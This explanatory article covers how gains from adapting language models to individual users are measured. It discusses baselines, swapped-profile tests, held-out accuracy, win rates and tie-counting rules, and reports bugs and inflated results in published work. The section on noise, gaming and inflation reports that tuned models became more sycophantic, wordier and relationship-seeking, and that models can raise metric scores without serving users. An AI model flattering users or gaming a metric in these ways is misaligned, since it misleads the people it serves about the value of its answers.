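# Measuring how much a language model gains from being adapted to one user

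## What a personalization gain is and what it is compared with

Personalizing a language model means changing its responses to suit one particular user. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people who ask a chatbot about genetic editing. One wants clinical figures and the remaining uncertainties, while the other wants to hear that it works like a smart eraser for mistakes in a recipe. A standard model gives both of them the same middling reply. Chat services with hundreds of millions of users now personalize routinely, and developers who adapt a model to its users usually report a personalization gain, which is the number of points by which the model improved. The size of the gain matters because adaptation can make a model less safe, and a developer who overestimates the gain will accept a greater loss of safety than the real gain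 justifies.

### How developers adapt a model to one user

The simplest method is to put a user profile in the model's prompt. A profile is text or data about the user, such as stated preferences, facts, past conversations, or a summary of these. This method works immediately and needs no training, but the model has to process the extra text with every request.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights instead. A full copy of the model for every user would be expensive, so developers usually train one shared model and store a small addition for each user. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that keeps a sequence of ten learned vectors for each user and places it in front of whatever that user types. Users with no data get a generic sequence. In their experiment, the prompted profiles used 38 times as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) as this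 method.

Developers can also adapt a language model to a user with a reward model, a separate model that gives each response a number meant to reflect how much people would like it. An ordinary reward model scores a response y to a prompt x as r(x, y). A per-user reward model adds the user u and computes r(x, y, u), so the same response can score high for one person and low for another. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the field's aim as finding, for each user, the model whose responses earn the highest average reward under that user's own reward function. The reward can guide training or the choice of words while the language model writes.

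Reward models learn mostly from preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one that the user prefers. The usual link between pairs and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one unit gives 73%, and a lead of two units gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so the absolute level of a reward has no meaning. Adding 100 to every reward would not change any prediction.

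One user rarely supplies enough pairs to train a model, so most methods also use other people's data. This makes the gain from personalization hard to measure, because some of the improvement has nothing to do with that user.

### The gain and the four metrics

Let S be a score on some metric. The personalization gain is

G = S(adapted) − S(baseline)

where the baseline is a model with no information about the user, scored on the same metric. Four metrics dominate the literature:

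- Prediction accuracy is the share of a user's held-out choices, meaning choices kept out of the training data, that the adapted model predicts correctly.
- The win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which the adapted model's response beats the baseline's.
- The reward score is the average number that a reward model, often a per-user one, gives to the responses.
- Profile fit is a rating of how well a response suits a written description of the user.

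Win rates and fit ratings can come from people, but they more often come from an LLM judge, a language model that compares or scores responses in place of a person.

A win rate already contains a comparison. A model compared with itself would win half the time, so the gain is the win rate minus 50%. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gave seven assistants coarse user profiles covering traits such as age, region and schooling. A trained reward model, which was also given the profile, compared the resulting responses with ones written without it. The profile-conditioned responses won only 45.2% of comparisons, a gain of −4.8 points.

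### The choice of baseline

A reported gain means little unless the reader knows which baseline score the developer subtracted. The most common baseline is the model before any adaptation. The gain then includes every effect of the adaptation, even those unrelated to individual users. For example, if training on preference pairs makes responses fuller and friendlier for everybody, all of that improvement counts as personalization.

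A model tuned on everyone's pooled data is a stricter baseline than an unmodified model. It has been trained on the same preference pairs without user labels, so G measures only the value of knowing which user expressed each preference. Kirk and colleagues ran both comparisons on the same people. They returned to 530 participants from 52 countries who had rated model responses two years earlier, and had each talk with four models without knowing which was which: an unmodified model, one tuned on the pooled ratings, one tuned with the per-user vectors, and one with a profile in its prompt. Participants preferred both tuned models to the unmodified and prompted ones, but the difference between the pooled and personal models was marginal. A developer with these results could truthfully report a clear personalization gain or almost none, depending on which baseline they used.

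The pooled baseline already includes some adaptation to the user. Kirk and colleagues point out that people who ask certain kinds of questions tend to like certain kinds of answers, and a pooled model can learn this from the questions alone. This makes G a little low.

The pooled model's accuracy also limits how large G can be. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the "room for personalization" as the gap between that accuracy and the rate at which users agree with themselves. In a dataset of Reddit summaries with five human annotators, the majority's choice matched each annotator's own choice 81% to 87% of the time. Dong and colleagues doubt that human consistency exceeds 90%, a figure they borrow from survey research. On that assumption, even a perfect personal model could add only three to nine points. In one of their synthetic datasets, which was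 built to include opposing tastes, the majority matched each simulated user only 51% to 59% of the time. Simulated users never contradict themselves, so the room there is more than 40 points. A method can therefore show a large gain on such data and still have little room to improve on the pooled model for real users.

A third option is to compare with the same model without the profile. *PersonaFeedback* (2025), a benchmark in which models pick the response that suits a given person, has a "No Persona" condition of this kind, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares reward models with and without a summary of the user. This is mostly the cleanest comparison when the profile is only added to the prompt, because nothing else changes, but not when the model was trained with profiles, because removing the profile creates a kind of input that was absent from its training.

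Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured how much the choice of baseline affects the apparent gain. Their model sorted news articles into 15 categories, using six items from the user's history. When they hid the history from the trained model, accuracy fell by 4.8 points. When they instead compared it with a second model trained without any history, the gap was only 2.3 points. More than half of the apparent gain therefore came from removing history that the first model had been trained to rely on.

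### Splitting the gain in two

Even a fair baseline leaves open why the adapted model did better. G has a general-quality part, which any user would get because the responses are simply better, longer or better formatted, and a user-specific part, which disappears when the model is adapted to somebody else. The swapped-profile test separates them. It scores the model for one user while the model works from another user's profile or data:

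G = [S(other's profile) − S(baseline)] + [S(own profile) − S(other's profile)]

The first bracket estimates the general-quality part and the second the user-specific part.

In an invented example, a baseline model scores 60 with a certain user, and the adapted model scores 70 with that user's profile, so G is 10. With a stranger's profile, the adapted model scores 67. Seven of the ten points therefore come from improvements that any profile would bring, such as more detailed responses, and only three are specific to the user. A developer who reports all ten points as personalization is correct about the total gain but overstates the user-specific part more than threefold.

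In real data, knowing the user can account for most of the gain. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, asked how much users would gain if a service picked the best of ten models' responses for them. They estimated people's tastes from about 115,000 votes on Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous responses. They then predicted that picking by prompt alone would win 54% of the time against the single best model, and that picking by prompt and user would win 65%. On their scale of user satisfaction, knowing the user accounted for 69% of the total gain. The 65% assumes that the service knows each user's tastes exactly, which no service does. After 40 simulated rounds of feedback, a learning system closed 58% of the gap between the two strategies. Still, the result is evidence against the suspicion that personalization gains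 come only from responses that are better for everyone. Researchers have also separated the two parts of the gain experimentally in a recommender system.

Hong and colleagues applied the swap to the evaluator instead of the assistant. Their reward model favored the profile-free response in 62.5% of comparisons when it had no information about the user, and in 54.8% when it had the true profile. A scrambled profile removed 57% of this 7.7-point shift, so that share depended on the right profile, and the rest came with any profile text.

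### Where the swapped-profile test misleads

The test result depends on whose profile the model receives, and it understates the user-specific part when that person is similar to the user. If the stranger in the invented example happened to share the user's tastes, the model might score 69 with the stranger's profile. The user-specific part would then shrink to one point, even though the model had learned the user's tastes well.

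A wrong profile can also do harm. If the stranger's profile misleads the model and the score drops to 55, the subtraction gives a user-specific part of 15 points, out of a total gain of ten, and a general-quality part of −5. The extra five points measure damage from the swap, so users who get the correct profile don't benefit from them.

This happens in practice, and on a large scale. Romanova and colleagues gave their news model a series of histories and compared each result with the model that had trained without any:

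| History given to the model | Accuracy | Difference from the model trained without history |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | +2.3 |
| Assembled from other users' articles, matched on category and text | 78.4% | +1.4 |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | −1.3 |
| None (hidden at test time) | 74.5% | −2.6 |
| A random user's | 69.2% | −7.9 |

Replacing a user's own history with a random user's produces a gap of 10.1 points, more than four times the actual gain of 2.3. Most of that gap arises because the random user's history makes the results worse. The gap also largely reflects differences in topic. When the researchers supplied only the six category labels, without any article text, it was still 86% as large. With the matched history, which covers the same topics but comes from other people, the gap falls to 0.9 points, and one of the researchers' two confidence intervals for it includes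 zero.

In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread with a different metric, which is how much a profile raises the log-probability per token that the model assigns to the user's actual text. The user's own records raised it by 0.041, records from other users on matching content by 0.024, and a complete stranger's profile by 0.005. About 41% of the gain is specific to the user if the baseline is the matched records, and about 88% if it is the stranger's profile.

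Substituting a more similar user's data does not always give a smaller gap. *PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) tested models that predicted which replies would persuade a given member of an online debating forum. Accuracy dropped most with data from similar users and partly recovered with data from dissimilar ones. The paper's explanation is that two people with similar posting histories may be persuaded by very different arguments, so the model confidently applies the wrong preferences, whereas an unrelated profile gives it little to apply and it falls back on general knowledge. If that is right, "similar" is too loose a word, because users who write about the same topics need not have the same tastes. The test understates the user-specific part of the gain only when the users share tastes.

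Liu and colleagues partly correct for the harm a substitute profile can do. They count a harmful substitute as worth zero rather than less than zero, and they give no credit for specificity unless the user's own profile beats having no profile. In the invented example with the harmful stranger, this lowers the specific part from 15 points to ten. Applied to the news figures, the rule gives a specific part of 2.3 points when the substitute is a random or similar user and 0.9 when it is the matched history. That range is wide for a small gain, but under this rule the specific part cannot exceed the gain itself.

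Another complication is that the gain may depend on whether the user was in the training data. Romanova and colleagues split their users into two groups, trained on one and tested on both. The advantage of a user's own history over a similar user's was 3.2 points for users in the training data and 0.65 points for new users, which is too small to distinguish from zero. They also trained models with each user permanently assigned someone else's history. Accuracy reached 78.9%, compared with 79.4% with the correct histories. One possible reason is that the history identified the user, which let the model use what it had learned in training about that user's articles. Such a gain is specific to the user but will not carry over to new users.

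### Noise, gaming and inflation

Three different faults can make a reported gain untrustworthy, and they call for different remedies.

Noise is variation that appears when the same measurement is repeated. Romanova and colleagues trained one of their models twice with identical settings, and accuracy fell from 74.5% to 73.5%. That random one-point difference is large compared with the 2.3-point gain under study. More users, comparisons and training runs reduce noise.

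A model games a metric when it raises its score without serving the user. Training toward the metric is enough to cause this, even if nobody intends it. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the tuned models became wordier, more sycophantic (readier to flatter and agree) and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Participants rewarded these traits in short conversations, but the researchers worry about their long-term effects.

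Inflation is a systematic overstatement caused by the measurement itself. The hidden-history baseline, for example, raised the measured gain from 2.3 points to 4.8, although no model exploited anything. Careless processing of outputs can also inflate a gain. An unchecked answer parser scored one of Romanova and colleagues' model designs 4.5 points too low but scored another correctly, so using the first as the baseline would have overstated the second's gain by 4.5 points.

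A larger sample reduces noise but doesn't correct for gaming or inflation. If either has distorted the measured gain, more data gives a more precise estimate that is still wrong.

### How researchers measure in practice

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) surveyed the papers at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. They found 43 with "personalized" or "personalization" in the title and kept the 31 that proposed a new method or evaluation. All 31 evaluated offline, on stored or simulated data. According to their introduction, 18 used synthetic users and 17 used LLM judges, but their appendix gives 14 and 18, so both figures are approximate. Only ten papers checked whether the judge was reliable. Two ran studies with real end users, one with eight people and the other with 1,233. A title search will have missed some work, and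 a single author did the labeling, but errors of that size would hardly change the overall results.

To test whether simulated users behave like the people they stand for, Kirk and colleagues had a language model play each of their participants in the same experiment. The simulation recovered the overall ranking of the four models, but it matched participants' individual judgments far less often than the participants agreed with themselves. The user-specific part of a gain depends on those individual judgments, so simulated users may not be good enough for measuring it.

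## Accuracy at predicting a user's held-out choices

Of the four metrics, prediction accuracy takes the least work to measure, because it reuses choices that users have already made and nobody has to write or judge a new response. But it depends heavily on which choices the developer hides from the model, and a model can score well above 50% without any personalization.

### The formula

Suppose the developer has hidden n preference pairs from user u. In each pair, the user preferred response y⁺ to response y⁻ on some prompt x. A per-user reward model gets the pair right if it gives y⁺ the higher reward, so the accuracy for this user is

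Acc(u) = (number of hidden pairs with r(x, y⁺, u) > r(x, y⁻, u)) / n

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, compute this for each of N users and then take the plain average:

Average accuracy = (1/N) × Σ Acc(u)

Accuracy depends only on which of the two responses gets the higher reward, so a pair that the user could hardly decide between counts as much as one where a response was plainly wrong for them.

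Some published code averages over pairs instead, which gives heavy users more weight. Suppose one user supplied 900 hidden pairs and nine others supplied 100 between them. A model that was right 80% of the time for the first user and 60% for the rest would score 78% over pairs but 62% over users. Both kinds of average can appear in the same table. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares a new method with seven baselines on votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). Two of the baselines came with code that averages over pairs, while the other methods averaged over users. Those two also ran on much older and smaller language models, so their low scores (58% to 65%, against about 80% for the others) are probably weak evidence about personalization.

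### Which choices to hide

A developer can test the model on new choices by users in the training data or on users who are absent from it. Cai and colleagues did both. For half of the users, they trained the model on some of each person's choices and tested it on the rest. They then adapted the model to each of the other users with a few of that person's choices, such as 50 pairs per annotator in a dataset of Reddit summaries, and tested it on the remaining ones.

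On PRISM, the dataset of rated conversations from which Kirk and colleagues later recruited their participants, the paper's own method scored almost the same for known users (65.3%) and new users (65.2%). The method may adapt well to new users, or it may learn little about any user. Cai and colleagues lean toward the second explanation for the earlier methods they tested, most of which barely improved on a pooled model.

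Evaluations need to split prompts as well as users. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses four sets of data: a training set, a validation set with the same users but different prompts, a calibration set with different users but the same prompts, and a test set in which both are new. The model learns the new users' tastes from the calibration set, and the test set then measures whether what it learned applies to new prompts.

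If a developer hides individual pairs at random instead, information can leak from the training data into the test. When a user ranks four responses to one prompt, the ranking yields six pairs. A model that has seen this user prefer A to B and B to C can infer the hidden choice between A and C without knowing anything about the user's tastes. Information can also leak between users who judged the same responses. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that a trained model can memorize which response usually wins on a given prompt, while an untrained baseline gains nothing from the overlap. The adapted model's lead over that baseline then grows for a reason unrelated to personalization. A pooled model trained on the same pairs could also memorize the winners, so the leak should inflate the adapted model's lead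 over it less. Eldagla and colleagues avoid the problem by hiding whole prompts and all their responses.

Synthetic data allows another shortcut. If a language model writes a separate response for each simulated user, and that user always prefers it, a reward model can predict the user's choices by recognizing tailored text. Eldagla and colleagues therefore had all their simulated users judge the same pool of responses.

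A formatting bug greatly inflated the accuracy measured with the released code for LoRe, a widely used method from 2025. LoRe models each user's reward function as a weighted mix of a few shared ones. Eldagla and colleagues ran the code and found that it stored preferred responses as ordinary text but rejected ones as Python lists, with brackets and quotation marks. The reward model could therefore tell them apart by punctuation alone, in both the training data and the held-out pairs. Fixing this lowered accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe started from. The code also computed the baseline incorrectly, because it used an arbitrary column of internal weights as the original model's reward function. Both accuracies used to calculate the gain were therefore wrong. The LoRe team confirmed to Eldagla and colleagues that the formatting bug had affected its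 published accuracies.

### Reading predictions off the adapted model

The accuracy of a reward model describes only the scorer, not the model that writes the responses. A developer who has fine-tuned the writing model can do without a reward model and compare how probable the tuned model makes each of the two responses. Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025), in *WikiPersonas*, use the average log-probability per token. For a response y of T tokens, it is

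score(y) = (1/T) × Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

The prediction is correct if the response the user prefers has the higher score. Without the division by T, longer responses would nearly always score lower, because each extra token lowers the sum.

This version of accuracy tests the model the user will talk to, but the score reflects everything that makes a text probable, including common phrases and plain wording, so it needs to be compared with the same model's score before tuning. It also measures only how the model ranks two finished texts, and the model might never write either of them. Tang and colleagues used an LLM judge to check the generated responses separately.

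Their data cover 50 famous people, whose public record makes their preferences easier to guess. GPT-4 proposed the people, wrote questions for them and chose which responses each would prefer. Human annotators agreed with its choices 78% of the time. Half of the questions are "personal", meaning that the person might ask them. The other half are "divergent", meaning that several people share the same question but should want different answers, for example about politics or diet.

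For each of ten of these people, the researchers trained a small addition to the model's weights, then tested it on the other nine as well. Accuracy on personal questions rose even for people whose preferences were not used in the training, but none of the improvement on divergent questions carried over to other people. This is a swapped-profile test with trained weights in place of the profile. The gain on personal questions is partly general, so a good test set also needs questions on which users want different things.

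### Room for personalization

How much personalization can help depends largely on how often a dataset's users disagree. Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets with very different rates of disagreement. The users in P-SOUPS are simulated and have opposing tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models stand in for users. TL;DR contains the Reddit summaries, judged by five human annotators. The table gives each method's accuracy with the largest training set.

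| | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which any user disagrees with the others | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% of users oppose the majority | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| Existing reward model, no further training | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Pooled model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Language model shown similar past choices | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| Shared model given a user ID | 50% | 72% | 61% |
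| Variational preference learning (compresses past choices into a hidden variable) | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| Group preference optimization (learns to predict from a few examples) | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| Separate model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Shared model with a learned vector for each user | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| Best method minus pooled model | +37 | +14 | +4 |

The same method comes first on all three datasets, but its gain ranges from four points on TL;DR to 37 on P-SOUPS. A paper that reported only the P-SOUPS result would make the method look about nine times as effective as a paper that reported only the TL;DR result. The choice of method also matters, but mainly where users disagree a lot, as they do on P-SOUPS. Three of the personalized methods did no better than guessing on that dataset, while on TL;DR even the best method gained little.

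The share of disputed pairs tends to rise with the number of users, because a single dissenting user makes a pair disputed, and the three datasets have between five and eight users. Some dissent among human annotators will also come from carelessness or indecision, which no model can learn as a taste. The second row of the table corrects for this only partly. It also ranks Personal-LLM below TL;DR, although the gain is larger on Personal-LLM. This is probably because a few of Personal-LLM's simulated users have very unusual tastes. The majority's choice matches one of them only 33% of the time.

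TL;DR also shows that a pooled model can make errors for reasons other than differences between users. The pooled model scored 64%, which leaves at most 26 points to gain under the assumed 90% limit on human consistency. Always predicting the majority's choice would gain 17 to 23 of those points, so most of the shortfall arises because the pooled model hasn't learned what the annotators have in common. A method that learned this better would be more accurate without being more personal, so even the four points on TL;DR may not all be user-specific.

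Adapting a model to each user can lower its accuracy when there is little training data. With 1,000 training pairs from TL;DR, the model with a learned vector for each user scored 57%, two points below the pooled model. It outperformed the pooled model only when trained on more data.

An average over users can also conceal large individual changes. Dong and colleagues report accuracy for each of the eight simulated users in Personal-LLM. Group preference optimization and the pooled model both average 72%, so the average gain is zero. But accuracy rose from 35% to 81% for the user with the most unusual tastes and fell from 82% to 46% for another user. Both changes matter if the aim of personalization is to serve people whom the majority view serves badly.

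Low individual scores are harder to interpret with real users. Cai and colleagues report that the worst-predicted tenth of PRISM users averaged about 38% accuracy under their method, well below what guessing would achieve. But each user supplies few test pairs, with a median of 15 in the split Eldagla and colleagues used. If the model's true accuracy were 65% for every user, and each had 15 independent test pairs, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 43%. Most of the apparent failure could therefore be due to chance.

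### A benchmark on which 50% is the wrong zero

*Personalized RewardBench* aims to provide pairs of responses that differ only in how well they suit one user. (It is separate from PersonalRewardBench, an older collection of real users' choices.) It contains 2,830 questions from as many users, in three areas: arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. Each question comes with a rubric of about five points that the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote two responses to each question, one when told to satisfy the rubric and one when told to avoid it. The first counts as the user's choice, but the users never saw either response, so accuracy measures agreement with the rubric.

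Five annotators rated all 5,660 responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers had the model rewrite those the annotators found unsatisfactory. The ranges below cover the averages in the three subject areas.

| | Factuality | Relevance | Helpfulness | Fit to the user's rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen responses | 4.94–4.99 | 4.97–4.99 | 4.89–4.97 | 4.84–4.93 |
| Rejected responses | 4.55–4.72 | 4.50–4.63 | 4.30–4.55 | 1.44–1.49 |

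The chosen responses score higher than the rejected ones on every quality measure in every subject area, by 0.40 to 0.67 points for helpfulness. These ratings don't support the researchers' conclusion that the chosen and rejected responses are equal in general quality and differ only in personal fit. The difference in rubric fit is far larger, at about 3.4 points, so the construction mostly worked. Some of the helpfulness gap may be a side effect of the procedure, because the annotators could see the rubric and a response that ignores what the user asked for is likely to seem less helpful. Still, a reward model that scores only general quality could pick the chosen response more often than chance.

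Models can score well above chance on this benchmark using general preferences alone. Without any user profile, most of the reward models and language models tested scored between 60% and 75%, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.94% on lifestyle questions. They should have scored about 50% if the paired responses differed only in personal fit. The paper attributes the higher scores to overlap between personal and general preferences. In one of its examples, a user with a problem at work wants advice on communicating with a supervisor. The chosen response encourages an open conversation, and the rejected one turns to technical matters. Almost anybody would prefer the chosen response, even though the criterion it meets comes from this user's own rubric.

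The reply is convincing as an explanation, but it changes how to read the scores. Gemini 3 Flash gets 76% on these questions without knowing who the user is, so the same score from a personalized reward model would be no evidence of personalization, even though it is 26 points better than guessing. The right baseline is the same model's score without the profile. To show that the system is useful, a developer should also compare it with the best profile-free model available.

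Writing style could explain part of the profile-free score. The researchers trained simple classifiers that saw only how often a response used words such as "the" and "of", or only features such as length and punctuation. These classifiers picked the chosen response 61% to 65% of the time, which is 11 to 15 points above guessing, though the researchers take this as reassurance that style is not a reliable shortcut. In a second check, they had another language model reword every response, and the accuracy of six reward models changed by no more than 2.1 points. Existing reward models therefore don't seem to depend on the exact wording, but a reward model trained on pairs made in this way could still learn the stylistic cues, as the classifiers did.

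Gemini 3 Flash scored between 97.8% and 99.1% when it received the user's rubric. It had also written the responses from those rubrics, so this partly confirms that it followed its instructions. But Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the human annotators on 97.5% of pairs when it scored the responses against the rubric, so the pairs have a clear answer for anyone who knows what the user wanted.

The best score without a profile is therefore more than 20 points below the score with the rubric. The researchers attribute this gap to personal preferences. It is unknown how much of the gap a real system could close, because a real system has a profile instead of the rubric. In this benchmark, the profile is the user's ten past questions most relevant to the new one, and these may not reveal what the user wants this time.

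Adding the raw profile to the prompt lowered accuracy on average for existing reward models, which had not been trained on such input. The researchers then trained a separate model to predict the rubric from the profile, and gave the reward models this prediction instead of the profile. This made up for the loss and often raised accuracy above the level reached without a profile. The profiles therefore contain some useful information, but less than the rubric does.

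Reward models trained with profiles gave mixed results. The researchers trained five kinds on Chatbot Arena data and tested each in the three subject areas, with and without a summary of the user. When the reward models were built on an 8-billion-parameter language model, the summary helped in 12 of 15 cases and raised accuracy by about two points on average. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it helped in only five and lowered accuracy by more than one point on average. The largest gain, 7.4 points, came from a low starting point. That reward model rose from 49.3% to 56.7%, still well below the 71.2% that the ordinary reward model built on the smaller language model scored on the same questions without a summary. For two of the five kinds, the condition labeled "without profile" still included some information about the user, so those comparisons measure only what the summary added to that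 information.

Accuracy on the benchmark also predicts only weakly how good the responses are that a language model produces under the reward model's guidance.

### Accuracy on real users

Constructed or simulated preferences, such as those in the three benchmarks that *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) uses, can be very generous to a personalized method. On Personal-LLM, Xu and colleagues raised accuracy for known users from 88.8% with a pooled model to 95.7%. Gains on real people's choices are smaller:

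| Study and data | Users tested | Without user information | Best result with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, PRISM | 1,287 | 64.4% | 65.3% | +0.9 |
| Xu and colleagues, Chatbot Arena, known users | 19 | 80.3% | 83.0% | +2.7 |
| Xu and colleagues, Chatbot Arena, new users | 19 | 78.1% | 81.0% | +2.9 |

The comparison on PRISM slightly overstates the personalized method's gain, because its best result uses a newer version of the underlying reward model than the baselines appear to use. With the older version, the method scored 64.9%, which reduces the gain to 0.5 points. None of the six other personalized methods or variants that Cai and colleagues tested scored higher than the pooled model on PRISM.

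The gain that Xu and colleagues report on Chatbot Arena could also have more than one source. Their method learns from several thousand extra responses that have no preference labels and that the pooled model never received. They did not test whether one user's reward model predicts another user's choices, so we don't know how much of the gain is specific to each user.

The measured gain from personalization can depend more on how well the pooled model was trained than on the personalization method. Cai and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both tested Cai and colleagues' method on the Reddit summaries, with 100 training pairs for each known annotator. The method's accuracy was similar in the two papers, at 69.6% in Cai and colleagues' and 70.0% in Xu and colleagues'. But the pooled model scored 67.8% in the first paper and 63.2% in the second, so the method gained 1.8 points in one and 6.8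 in the other. Xu and colleagues' pooled model also did worse than an existing reward model with no training on these data, which scored 64.5%. This suggests that the pooled model was poorly trained. Its results also varied widely from run to run.

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) instead measured accuracy by giving a language model the prompt and both responses and asking which one the user would prefer. To make the test harder, they built PersonalRewardBench from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, keeping only users with at least five pairs, questions that seemed to allow for personalization, and pairs on which five LLM judges disagreed. This reduced Chatbot Arena from 13,383 users to 131. Other papers have since used PersonalRewardBench, including *P-GenRM* (2026).

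Filtering out the pairs on which judges agree removes most of the easy ones, which lowers accuracy. Without user information, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model predicted 56.7% of the remaining Chatbot Arena choices, compared with roughly 80% for Xu and colleagues' pooled model on votes from the same website, though the methods also differ. Any gain on these disputed pairs would be smaller across a user's ordinary conversations.

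With user information, the results depended on its form:

| Information given to the 70-billion-parameter model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Demographic details | not available | 53.9% |
| Notes on the user from earlier conversations | 57.6% | 54.2% |
| Written description of the user, inferred from past choices | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected past choices, with reasoning | 62.0% | 57.8% |

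The margins of error are about four points for Chatbot Arena and 1.2 for PRISM. Only the past choices clearly improved accuracy, by 5.3 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 on PRISM. The written description, which is closest to the profiles that chat services keep, lowered accuracy by three points on Chatbot Arena and made little difference on PRISM. Some of the gain from past choices may not come from learning about the user, because one person's votes also show the model how people on that website vote in general. Examples from a stranger might have helped as well.

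Eldagla and colleagues tested this possibility with reward models. Their method gives each user a set of weights that is the sum of a shared part and a personal deviation. Setting every deviation to zero leaves one model for everyone, so the resulting change in accuracy shows how much the personal part contributes. They applied the method to Community Alignment, a large international dataset of preferences, using 200 users with a median of 225 pairs each. The full model was 3.0 points more accurate than the existing reward model. Removing all the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so nearly all of the gain came from the shared part.

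They also used one user's reward function to predict another user's choices. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, a user's own function did no better than a stranger's. Even the 37 people with at least 250 pairs showed no gain. For new users, a model adapted to between five and 50 of their choices never beat the shared model, and with five choices it was 1.2 points worse. Adaptation did help with the simulated users in Personal-LLM, where Dong and colleagues had found that 30 pairs from a new user were enough to raise accuracy from 74% to 83%.

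A result of zero could also mean that the method can't detect personal tastes. To check, Eldagla and colleagues built 60 simulated users with known, often opposing tastes. For these users, a user's own reward function beat another user's by 40 points. They also planted opposing preferences in the real PRISM data, with only 15 pairs per user, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can thus find strong tastes even with little data, but it might miss weak ones. It matched only about half of the simulated users to their own tastes. All the experiments relied on one existing reward model's internal representation of the responses, which may leave out some of what individuals care about.

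## Win rates against a non-personalized model

A win rate is closer to what matters to a user than prediction accuracy, because it tests the responses that the adapted model writes. But it is hard to interpret without knowing how the developer counted ties and who judged the responses. Depending on how ties are counted, the same set of choices can produce a win rate of 60%, which suggests that personalization helps more often than it hurts, or one of 57% or 43%. Replacing the user with an LLM judge can change the result by far more.

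### How choices become a percentage

The developer sends the same prompt to the adapted model and to the baseline, then shows the two responses side by side, in random order and without labels. Somebody picks the better one. After many comparisons, the developer reports the percentage that the adapted model won.

The order has to be random because position affects choices. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, each of the four models was equally likely to appear in any of four positions, so each position would have held the favorite about 25% of the time if position had no effect. For the human participants, the last position held it 28.6% of the time and the others 23% to 24%. Participants simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o were far more biased. When they held their own conversations with the models, they ranked the first model best in 44.9% of trials and the last in 7.2%. With a judge like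 that, a developer who always put the adapted model first would report a large gain even if the two models were identical. Random order prevents this by splitting the choices that position decided evenly between the models. Those choices still pull the win rate toward 50%, so a biased judge can also hide a real gain.

The win rate also depends on who judges the responses. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, 28 volunteers each compared 30 pairs of responses. The system learned each volunteer's tastes from the first 15 choices, and the other 15 pairs tested its personalized responses against GPT-4o's. The volunteers preferred the personalized response in 67% of these test comparisons. They were rating responses personalized to them, which is the kind of rating a developer should want. However, the personalized responses were modified versions of GPT-4o's own, so some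 of the gain may come from the modification rather than the personalization. Repeating the test with responses personalized to a different volunteer's tastes would show how much.

Other people's judgments can be less favorable. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) had three annotators compare generic responses with ones that a model wrote using facts about the user. The annotators had already agreed that these facts were relevant to the question, but they saw only marginal benefits from personalization, and for some open-source models they judged the personalized responses worse.

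Finally, the developer has to decide what to ask the judge. In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained a separate model for each of several preferences, such as concise or friendly answers, and averaged the weights of the models that matched a given user. Their eight simulated users each had three preferences. The judge compared two responses on each preference separately, and the response that did better on balance won. This measures how well a model follows stated preferences. When GPT-4 judged general helpfulness instead, the best model was one trained on general preferences, without personalization. The method in *Less Is Personal* showed a smaller difference of this kind, winning 60% to 61% of comparisons on consistency with the user's style but 54% to 56% on faithfulness to the task.

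### Counting ties

A judge will often find two responses equally good. Let W, L and T be the adapted model's wins, losses and ties. The developer can drop the ties, count each one as half a win, or count each one as a loss:

Ties dropped: W / (W + L)

Ties halved: (W + T/2) / (W + L + T)

Ties as losses: W / (W + L + T)

Jang and colleagues dropped them. They compared their merged model with the unmodified model it was built from, using GPT-4 as the judge for 400 comparisons and crowdworkers for 240. For the crowdworkers, a tie included cases where both responses were bad. The appendix lists the counts, so the win rate can be recalculated under each rule:

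| Judge | Wins | Losses | Ties | Ties dropped | Ties halved | Ties as losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 173 | 116 | 111 | 59.9% | 57.1% | 43.3% |
| Crowdworkers | 105 | 67 | 68 | 61.0% | 57.9% | 43.8% |

Dropping ties always moves the win rate further from 50% than halving them does. If t is the share of comparisons that end in a tie, then

gain with ties dropped = (gain with ties halved) / (1 − t)

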